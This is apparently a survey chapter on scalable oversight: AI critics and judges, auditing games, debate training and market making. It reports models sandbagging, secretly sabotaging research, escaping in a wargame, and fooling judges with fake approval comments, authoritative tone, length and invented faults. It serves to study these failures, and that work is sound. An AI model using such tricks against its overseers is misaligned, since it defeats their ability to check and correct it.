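| Debater and judge | Task | Wrong answers the critic objected to | Right answers the critic objected to | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself |
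|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 78% | 1% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 49% | 3% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73% | 5% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 47% | 4% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 63% | 16% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

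The gain from adding a critic followed the two conditions given earlier: the critic has to tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can alone, and the judge has to check what the critic says. The critic's detection rate didn't predict the gain. The Opus critic objected to only half of the wrong answers and helped a great deal, while the smaller Qwen critic objected to nearly two-thirds and didn't help. It also isn't enough for a model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, because that was true in every pairing, even where the critic didn't help.

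The gpt-oss judge often didn't check the critic's claims. In one case, a program should have printed 1 when its input was 0, but it printed 4. The gpt-oss critic found this fault and pointed to that input, but the judge credited the program with a special case for 0 that the code does not contain, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its false rejection rate changed little. Reducing false acceptances is more useful than reducing false rejections if the verdicts will be used as rewards, because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to produce more like it.

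The critic helps more when the judge does worse without it. When Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen3.5-35B judge simpler instructions, its consultancy score rose and the critic's contribution fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When they instead replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic, the contribution fell to 3.3 points. With both changes it was 1.9 points, which could be chance. Scores with a critic barely moved. Part of the headline gain therefore came from a poorly instructed judge. This is still not a reason to drop the critic, because an overseer of a more capable system is in the position of the weak judge.

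In the successful pairings, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. For the Gemini pairing, stopping after that statement cut the cost per puzzle from $0.49 to $0.13. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not work as well as the critic. In the theory of debate, each further exchange lets the judge settle harder questions. Rebuttals probably mattered less here because the judges could already see the whole program or grid, and one good objection showed them where to look. Elasky and colleagues did not train any model on the verdicts, so rebuttals may still be useful in training. A critic trained to win may also behave differently from one that is free to agree.

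Sometimes the fault is in the test rather than the program. An AI reviewer flagged problems in 57% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates and said that both end dates counted, so 1 to 10 January should give ten entries, but the test required nine. A critic who says that a program returning ten entries will fail this test is correct, but hasn't found a fault in the program, because the program follows the task's instructions.

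### When a critic is worse than none

Many automated systems act on a critique immediately, without a judge who could reject it. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in automated machine learning, where a program searches for a good way to build a predictive model from a table of data. In each of eight rounds, a language model reviewed the results so far and named one of 96 designs to try next. At the end, the system kept the best design it had tried. The researchers compared this with a search that picked designs at random.

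With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, as the critic, the guided search had a lower AUC than random search on seven of eight datasets. AUC is the chance that a predictive model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The critic typically lowered AUC by about 0.03, and in the worst case from 0.93 to 0.68. Good guidance could have raised it by only about 0.005, because random search already came close to the best design available.

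Random mistakes cost little in such a search. The system never loses its best result, and a random pick is what it would have made without a critic. The harm comes from advice that consistently leads away from good designs. Du and colleagues describe this with a simple model. In a share *q* of rounds the critic is competent, and its pick is as good as the best of *m* random picks. In a share β it is harmful and wastes the round. In the remaining rounds it picks at random. A search of *T* rounds is then worth *T* × (1 + *q*(*m* − 1) − β) random picks on average, and the critic can beat random search only if

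*q(m − 1) > β*

If *q* is 0.25 and *m* is 3, eight rounds with the critic are worth ten random picks when β is 0.25. When β is 0.6, they are worth 7.2, so the system would do better without the critic.

A critic can satisfy the inequality and still do worse than random picking. Suppose half of all designs are good, *q* and β are both 0.3, and *m* is 3. The left side is 0.6, twice the right, yet the critic picks a good design in only 46% of rounds, against 50% for random picks. When good designs are common, choosing the best of three adds little, while a wasted round loses a 50% chance of success.

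The harm almost disappeared when the same critic could choose from 250 designs over 20 rounds. Stronger critics generally did less damage, though the damage did not fall steadily with model size, and Llama-3.3-70B still did worse than random search on five of six datasets. In every run, a single call to the model both criticised the results and chose the next design, so the experiments show the danger of following a critic's advice unchecked, which is greater than the danger of only hearing it.

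### Weak critics and strong models

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that even a weak critic can help a strong model. A small model criticised a larger model's answer, which the larger model then revised. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, a critic with 3.8 billion parameters raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 62% to 72%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them alone raised a stronger model's score from 72% to 75%, a gain of two problems. Some of this gain may come from the chance to revise, which the comparison model did not get.

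Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, isolated the effect of critiques by comparing revision with and without one. Even a critic with 0.6 billion parameters improved the average result on all five tasks, by 8 to 11 points in planning, logic and code optimisation. A critic about fifty times larger added only a little more. In one meeting plan, the small critic flagged a 60-minute meeting that should have lasted 75 minutes. The large critic also flagged another meeting that began before the other person was free.

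The size of the reviser mattered much more. With a 32-billion-parameter model as both author and critic, 12 of 30 combinations of task and reviser produced a final result worse than the first draft. Yang and colleagues examined 50 drafts that the smallest reviser had made worse. In 41 cases, the reviser damaged parts of the draft that were already right, even though the critique was not misleading. In the other nine, it followed bad advice that the large reviser ignored.

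Whether a weak critic helps therefore depends heavily on who receives its criticism. A strong reviser can use the good advice and ignore the rest, but a search that follows every suggestion also acts on the bad advice. In scalable oversight, the recipient is usually the weak judge, who is more like the small reviser than the strong one.

The strong models in these experiments were also trying to get the right answer. A vague hint that the password check needs another look would help a coding model trying to make the login page work, but a model trying to slip a bad change through would have no reason to act on it. The reviewer might not know what to do with the hint either. Jin and colleagues then trained strong models with weak critiques and again saw improvements, but they kept only the critiques that led to a correct revision. That required knowing the correct answers, which an overseer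 of a more capable system often doesn't know.

### Auditing games

The critics described so far were looking for honest mistakes. An auditing game tests whether an objector can find a fault that another party has hidden. A red team plants the fault, for example by training a model to pursue a secret goal, and a blue team, acting as the objector, tries to find it.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind, using a model trained to pursue a hidden objective without revealing it. Three of the four blue teams found the objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, their success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

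*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) set a harder problem, detecting models that sandbag, meaning that they hide how capable they are. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and one blue team had to identify those two. The blue team first had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine their internal workings, but not train them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the three models that didn't sandbag. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

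Training on a single worked example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An overseer might therefore be able to remove sandbagging without being able to tell which models were doing it.

AI systems can also act as the blue team. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts for the suspect model, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for reading a model's internal workings helped less.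 Some tools found useful evidence that the investigator then failed to use, much as the gpt-oss judge failed to use its critic's objection.

That test allowed ten guesses, which hides the harm done by wrong ones, and every model in it had something to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes the opposite case, in which an AI auditor read answers from a model with nothing planted in it. The auditor correctly concluded that the model had no hidden quirk in only 8% of trials with one way of questioning it, and in about half of trials with two other ways. When the auditor invented a quirk, it usually claimed that the model secretly wanted to keep users engaged, a suspicion vague enough to fit almost any chatbot.

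In a November 2026 game, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors could detect sabotage of AI safety research. One expert carried out ten experiments honestly and then ran them again in a way that would reach a wrong conclusion, producing 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records. For each record, an auditor had 90 minutes of working time and could see the commands and file changes, use AI assistants and rerun experiments.

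The 25 human auditors did little better than guessing at telling sabotaged records from honest ones. Their AUC was 0.59, and its uncertainty range includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Given a sabotaged record, they fully identified a planted fault 17% of the time. Nobody found any part of 16 of the 33 faults. The best AI auditors seem to have done better, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 had an AUC of 0.73 and fully identified 32% of the faults, but the sample of experiments was so small that the difference from the human auditors could be due to chance.

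More auditors would help, because they notice different things. With half credit for a partial diagnosis, a single human audit scored 22% on average. Taking the better of two audits for each fault raised this to 34%, and pooling every audit of a record raised it to 47%. Those gains depend on someone being able to pick the right diagnosis out of the wrong ones. False alarms are also a problem if sabotage is rare. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of real projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits that raised an alarm would involve sabotage.

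One saboteur, who already knew the honest results, produced all 12 sabotaged records, and other saboteurs might be easier or harder to catch. Somebody also planted the fault on purpose in every one of these games. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that a tool that helps auditors find planted behaviours may help less with those that arise on their own.

### Oversight across a fixed gap in skill

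Auditing games differ too much in their rules for anyone to compare their success rates directly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put several kinds of oversight on a common scale by borrowing Elo ratings from chess. If the overseer has rating *E*₁ and the model trying to get past it has rating *E*₂, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

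Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Engels and colleagues rated models' skill at four games and compared it with their general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on rival answers. A gap in general ability can mean a larger or smaller gap at a particular game. The table gives the overseer's estimated success when the other model is 400 points ahead in general ability.

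| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group, through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These estimates let the overseer work in stages, so that a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Success falls further as the gap in strength between the two models grows.

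Debate comes out best partly because judges improved with general ability, while more capable debaters were no better at beating them. But a judge choosing between two debaters would be right half the time by guessing, so the 51.7% figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. The figure also depends on the debaters really opposing each other. In the code game, more capable attackers won more often, mainly because their altered programs more often worked. Among the programs that worked, theirs were no harder to detect.

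The percentages are rough guides at best, because the models date from early 2025, many of the malicious changes would have been obvious to a person, and the escape happened in a role-play that another model refereed. Still, three of the four games suggest that an overseer at this disadvantage usually loses.

### What a pass shows

If a blue team catches every fault a red team has planted, that shows only that this red team could not hide those faults from this blue team, given the blue team's time and access. In a trial game run by Taylor and colleagues, the red team made only a token effort, and simple questioning mostly worked, though it missed one sandbagger. In the final game the red team tried in earnest, and the blue team got four of the five models wrong in the first phase, even though it had more time and tools than in the trial. A developer who had stopped after the trial would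 have greatly overestimated the methods.

If a red team attacks a login page for a week and fails to break in, that shows only that the attacks it tried didn't work. Another team might think of one that does.

A clean report should reassure the reviewer more when *d* is higher. Suppose she thinks a change has a 20% chance of containing a fault, and her auditors never raise false alarms. If they find 73% of faults, as the larger Qwen critic did, a clean report lowers that chance to about 6%. If they find 17%, as the human auditors of sabotaged research did, it lowers the chance only to about 17%.

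But she can estimate *d* only from earlier tests, which contain only the faults that earlier red teams thought of. Taylor and colleagues decline to give a detection rate because they had only ten models and one blue team. Catching one fault also doesn't show that the search is complete. In one of the sabotaged research records, four of the five auditors fully identified one serious fault and the fifth partly identified it, but none found either of the other two.

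## Judges who can be won over by bad arguments

When a critic points out a fault, the judge has to decide whether it is real. Debate training bases the critic's reward on that decision, so an invented fault that the judge believes earns the critic as much reward as a real one.

### Why a reward for winning rewards persuasion

Suppose three in four of the coding model's changes are sound. A critic finds the fault in 60% of the others and convinces the judge in 80% of those cases. If it objects only when it has found a fault, it wins on 12% of all changes. Now suppose it also invents a fault whenever it finds none, and the judge believes 30% of these inventions. The critic then wins on 37.5% of all changes. About two-thirds of those wins come from invented faults, and 22.5% of all changes are sound ones that the judge wrongly rejects.

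Training then strengthens whichever skill raises the critic's win rate more. If the critic learns to find 70% of faults instead of 60%, its win rate rises by 1.25 points. If it learns to make the judge believe 40% of the faults it invents instead of 30%, its win rate rises by 8.5 points. Unless bluffing is much harder to learn than finding faults, training will mostly make the critic better at bluffing.

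The true answer is more persuasive when the honest side can show the judge something that the dishonest side cannot. For example, a critic of the login change can name a wrong password that the new code accepts, and the reviewer can type it in. But the reviewer can be persuaded of a false answer when she can't check the claim, or when she responds to things either side can supply, such as length, a confident tone or the last word. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that measure, eloquent debaters do no harm as long as the true answer is the one they can argue most persuasively.

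### Early experiments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two debaters a science-fiction story that the judge could not read. Debate raised model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76% and people's from 60% to 88%. The judge's accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. But the experiment relied on explicit safeguards. A tool marked which quotations came from the story, and the team limited each debater's argument to 150 words, partly because model judges favoured longer ones. Khan and colleagues concede that without verified quotations, a debater could have made up a different story.

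*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the experimenters assigned the consultant an answer to argue for. But on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, results were mixed, and debate often did little better than letting the judge answer alone. When the consultant chose its own answer, the judge found that answer equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

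Neither team trained its debaters on the judges' verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did so on a reading task and found that judges became more accurate.

### Training against a judge that never changes

Google DeepMind's debate training study, published in August 2026, is a harder test because training gives a model very many chances to find bad arguments that persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues also froze the judge, so it could not learn from its mistakes.

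One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both solver and critic, with a different prompt for each role. Sharing weights may make it easier for the two roles to coordinate. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave the solver a reward of *r* and the critic 1 − *r*. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The team hid the right answers from the judge and the debaters and used them only to measure accuracy. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

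The team compared debate with two other ways of training the solver: a judge without a critic, and a program that checked each answer against the correct one.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Accuracy with further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levelled off |

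The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers, a gain of only two percentage points. The team estimates a 99.87% chance that debate's peak is really the higher one, but admits that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer who has no answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. Training too long made the solver much worse with the judge alone but did little harm when there was also a critic.

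To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts carry no information:

*MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))*

Here TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.63. If the solver then learns to persuade the judge to accept 25 of the 30 wrong answers, the MCC falls to about 0.15. The solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90, even though it has learned no mathematics.

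When training used the judge alone, rewards rose while the MCC fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

The transcripts partly explain how the unopposed solver won over the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. In the login example, the coding model would add a comment to its own change saying that the security team had approved it. About 90% of the solver's answers contained such impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

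The solver that faced a critic did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. Its critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

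### The word limit

The critic behaved this well only because of the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, and the solver's accuracy collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the work. A likely reason is that a solver that loses whether it is right or wrong learns nothing from its reward.

The critic also benefits from going after the solver, because it can read the solution and adapt its attack, while the solver has to prepare for any attack. In the two-turn version, no one replies to the critic.

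The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on the critic's objections, with a penalty proportional to the excess. Only the visible objection counted toward the limit, so the critic could still reason privately at length before writing. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the game.

A penalty proportional to the number of words over the limit can discourage padding while leaving room for useful explanations. Suppose the critic loses 0.1 for every 100 words over the limit. Padding that raises its expected reward by 0.05 per 100 words now lowers its total, but the critic still gains from an explanation that needs 100 extra words and raises its expected reward by 0.4. To set the penalty, the designer has to know roughly how much length alone can sway the judge. A judge who is more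 easily swayed requires a larger penalty, which also discourages more of the useful explanations.

Kenton and colleagues concede the resulting loss of clarity, which would probably do more harm in software than in competition mathematics. If the login change is unsafe only because of how three files interact, a critic limited to 150 words may be able to assert the fault but not demonstrate it, and the reviewer then has to trust the critic.

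The limit also addresses only one of the judge's weaknesses. Even with it in place, the critics wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The team thinks judge hacking is the likely outcome without restrictions. This view counts heavily against the claim that opposed incentives make explicit safeguards unnecessary, because the team is optimistic about debate and its method otherwise worked.

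Restrictions alone didn't work either. When the team made an unopposed solver write in numbered steps of limited length, it peaked at a lower accuracy and then fooled the judge more badly than before. Showing the judge two solutions side by side sped up hacking. Early trials with a critic that did not learn alongside the solver, or with draws allowed, did no better than training without a critic. In this study, then, the safeguard and the contest worked only in combination.

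### Knowing the answer and getting it across

In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues separated the critic's ability to classify solutions from its ability to persuade the judge. They froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its initial verdict too rarely.

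In the inspection formula, *d* is the model's chance of finding a fault, and *a* is the chance that the judge credits a valid objection. The model could learn to raise *d* but had much more trouble raising *a*. Better critics may therefore add little if the judge stays the same.

The team also trained on only a fifth of the problems to test what carries over to new ones. Skill at convincing the judge carried over better than skill at solving problems correctly, plausibly because a trick that fools the judge on one problem fools it on most others, while each new problem may need different mathematics. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could teach a model to fool it on many others.

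When the team weakened the judge further, by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words, the critic behaved worse. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and these tactics often succeeded. Letting the solver reply helped, and the weakened judge then supported nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did without a reply. The solver's replies also relied on capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. With the standard judge, a reply made no difference. Similarly, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict in the untrained debates that Elasky and colleagues ran.

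### The case for debate

The critic's tricks are less worrying if the developer never uses the critic's output. After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the case is good. Even if the critic lied, they would still say the protocol was working, provided the solver learned to give correct answers that stand up to attack.

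Some of their results support this view. In one experiment, the team told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in debates without those instructions.

Rewards also proved stronger than instructions. The team told some solvers to give wrong answers. At first they complied, sometimes clumsily. One wrote, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training they ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly, because correct answers won more often. The reward for winning also made the critic less honest. Its usual prompt called it an "Honest Broker" with a duty to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. Later it hardly ever did, and it behaved just like critics whose prompt told them to attack.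 An overseer therefore can't rely on a prompt to keep a critic honest if training rewards the critic for winning.

Misalignment caused by a prompt is mild, as the team says, and a goal learned in training might be harder to remove.

The broader argument for debate is that a fixed judge always has weaknesses, and a solver trained against it for long enough will find them. In every setup the team tried, a solver trained against the judge alone learned to fool it. A critic made from the same model becomes more capable as the solver does, so the judge gets better help as the solver gets better at fooling it. Fixed rules lack this advantage because they don't improve until someone revises them.

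The method may look better on mathematics than it would on other tasks, however, because a wrong step in a calculation is wrong no matter who describes it. The researchers expect a model judge to have more trouble telling a plausible argument from a sound one on questions of taste or judgement. They also measured accuracy only by final answers, so a solver could reach the right number by bad reasoning and still count as correct. Debate training took longer, partly because only half of each batch went to improving the solver's answers.

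### A study in which the critic got the better of the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026), whose concurrent study Kenton and colleagues discuss, used a similar design and got a less reassuring result. Their solver also became more accurate at mathematics, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this reward hacking worsened during training.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training. Their judge could also mostly tell right answers from wrong ones. They limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words), which Kenton and colleagues believe was meant to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, and did not need to limit its reasoning.

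This explanation is plausible, because a critic facing a solver that is nearly always right can gain little except by bluffing. A tight limit on reasoning might have a similar effect, because it gives the critic little opportunity to look for a real error. But the two studies used different models, problems and training methods, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Both studies indicate that a critic in training will exploit a weak judge if it can.

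### People and models as judges

All the judges in those training runs were AI models. People might be harder to fool, or at least be fooled by different things. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper, tested 507 people on claims about ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, one true and one false. The experimenters arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

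Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, there was no real change in accuracy (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but people became more confident. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy after a debate. When people who had read a debate, including those who then discussed it in groups, reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, so an overseer who relied on them would need another way to settle the rest.

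Debate had mixed effects on model judges. Among judges with no imposed beliefs, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. All three small open models got worse, with Gemma-3-4B falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some models told to hold a particular belief improved, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

Most of the larger models were still better judges than people, starting at around 85% or higher and finishing well above the human score. They probably knew many of the facts from their training data, so they had much less to learn from debate than people did. The small models are more troubling because they started well above chance, and listening to two stronger models argue made them less accurate.

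The experimenters also tried panels of judges. Weighting people's votes by their confidence brought accuracy after a debate to 65.3%. Panels of copies of one model did not improve significantly, and discussion tended to produce conformity. In seven-member panels of this kind, judges in the minority who held the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models, minority judges gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different personal background, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Either way, adding copies of the same judge seems a poor defence against an argument that fools one of them.

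### Arguing for what one believes

Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth. In most experiments, though, a debater "lies" only in the sense that it was assigned the wrong answer. A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer may defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests belief separately from truth by using 145 questions without a settled answer, mostly moral dilemmas. It counts a position as a model's belief if the model gave it consistently when the question was repeated and reworded. All four models tested were more persuasive when they defended positions they believed.

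However, when a different model compared single arguments side by side, it rated those that went against the debater's belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it may in people, but they doubt how far this comparison holds for AI. If the pattern is general, a judge who scores each argument's quality could favour the insincere side, even though its arguments lose debates more often.

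The models also adapted to their audience. Before some debates, the experimenters described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and let the model pick a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without such a description. A debater trained to win over a particular judge would have even more reason to learn what that judge wants to hear.

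Speaking second was a large advantage in five of the six model pairings, which matters for any design that gives the critic the last word. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also chose the same position on a given question in about 78 to 86% of cases, whichever model argued for it. Its own opinions probably decided many of these debates. Since the questions have no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether those opinions led the judge towards the truth.

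### Asking the parties to agree

If a weak judge can't tell good arguments from bad ones, another option is to give the judge less to decide. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, replace the contest with a joint search for the truth. Two models that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. After each exchange, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. Once they agree or reach five turns, the judge reads the discussion and answers the question.

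The team tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, on each of which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. Averaged over twelve combinations of models, judges and question sets, the results were:

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent reports | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

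Debate did no better than picking one of the two models' answers by coin toss, and it did worse than giving the judge two reports from models that never interacted. So seeing each side attack the other hindered these judges on average.

Cooperation's advantage over debate depended on the models and the judge. Its average lead was 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, and 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. When the team ranked judges by how well they answered unaided, cooperation led by 6.3 points with the weakest, while debate led by about three points with the stronger ones. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, likewise found that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

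The cooperative score reflects the two models more than the judge, because the models agreed in at least 96% of cases and the judge almost always accepted what they agreed on. An overseer who had always trusted the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the cooperative method, but she would have had to know in advance which model was stronger.

This makes the judge harder to mislead with rhetoric, but leaves it little to contribute when both models are wrong. Jiang and colleagues call a false consensus an "agreement trap". In those cases the model that began with the right answer has abandoned it, and the judge sees no dissent that might prompt a closer look.

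Their method also assumes that both models are honestly looking for the right answer. They argue that debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models. This is true when both sides dishonestly favor the same answer, but debate at least rewards one side for objecting. If the coding model was trying to get the login change approved and the second model had no incentive to stop it, a cooperative discussion could end after one turn, and the reviewer would read that both models consider the line safe.

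## When other traders cancel out a manipulator

In a cooperative discussion, nobody earns anything by objecting. In Hubinger's AI safety via market making, the adversary does. Its reward for each round is the distance its argument moves the other model's prediction of what the human will finally believe. When the rounds end, the human gives her own probability, *h*, that the answer is "yes". The predicting model, or predictor, then incurs a loss for its prediction *p* of

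*−h · log p − (1 − h) · log(1 − p)*

The predictor's loss is lowest when its prediction, *p*, equals the reviewer's final confidence, *h*. If the reviewer ends up 40% confident that the login change is safe, the loss is 0.87 for a prediction of 70% and 0.67 for a prediction of 40%, using natural logarithms. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

The adversary is a manipulator by design, since it gets the same reward for moving the prediction 30 points with a lie as with the truth. Hubinger relies on the next round to undo the lie. Suppose the adversary falsely says that the change lets people in without a password, and the prediction falls from 70% to 40%. In the next round, the adversary could earn another 0.3 by showing a test record that disproves the claim and brings the prediction back to 70%. But the predictor's loss depends on the human's final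 judgment, so it learns that the lie's effect won't last and stops reacting to it, and the adversary no longer earns anything by telling it.

This works only if a trader earns more by correcting the lie than by telling another. If the prediction is at 40%, a second lie that lowered it to 5% would earn 0.35, more than the correction would. Hubinger concedes that people may find some false arguments more convincing than any true one, even after hearing every reply. An argument might also persuade the reviewer to stop reading, and the prediction would then settle at a wrong value.

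The process may also never settle. If the predictor always gave the right answer immediately, no argument would change its answer and the adversary would get no reward. The adversary could do better by being unpredictable. Suppose the question is how many of 100 hidden coins show heads, and the human counts each coin she hasn't seen as half a head. Every coin the adversary uncovers moves her estimate by half a head, so the adversary keeps getting rewarded if it uncovers coins at random. Hubinger replies that this strategy works only if the adversary considers how its habits shape the predictor, and he wants training to prevent it from doing so.

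Another reason he needs a short-sighted adversary is that a patient one could move the prediction from 70% to 40%, back to 70% and down to 40% again, earning a total reward of 0.9 for evidence worth 0.3. His proposal depends on an explicit safeguard, in which the human inspects both models, with the predictor's help, for signs of planning beyond the current step.

### What later work has built on market making

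*From Competition to Coordination* ran a version of the scheme on language models from three families, using the same model as predictor and adversary. It compared each model's last answer with its first. On average, Qwen models gained six to ten percentage points on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. GPT models gained one to three points on four sets and lost one point on the fifth. Llama models gained five points on a test of common misconceptions, but only about one on three other sets, and lost about a point on the fifth. Some of these gains may come simply from letting a model reconsider its first answer.

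The rounds stopped once three successive predictions were within 20 points of one another. Predictions of 45%, 52% and 60% would count as settled, even though the answer had just changed from "no" to "yes". The experiment also assumed that both models took part in good faith, so it doesn't test whether the scheme can withstand a manipulator.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) extends market making from yes-or-no forecasts to decisions in general. It starts from a weakness in paying for information as soon as someone has read it. Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a change is faulty. A true but one-sided remark raises this to 40%, and further context would bring it down to 20%. If she scores her forecasts logarithmically and pays for the improvement in score she expects right after reading, a seller earns 0.31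 for the remark alone but only 0.04 for the remark and the context together. A seller who knows both will therefore withhold the context.

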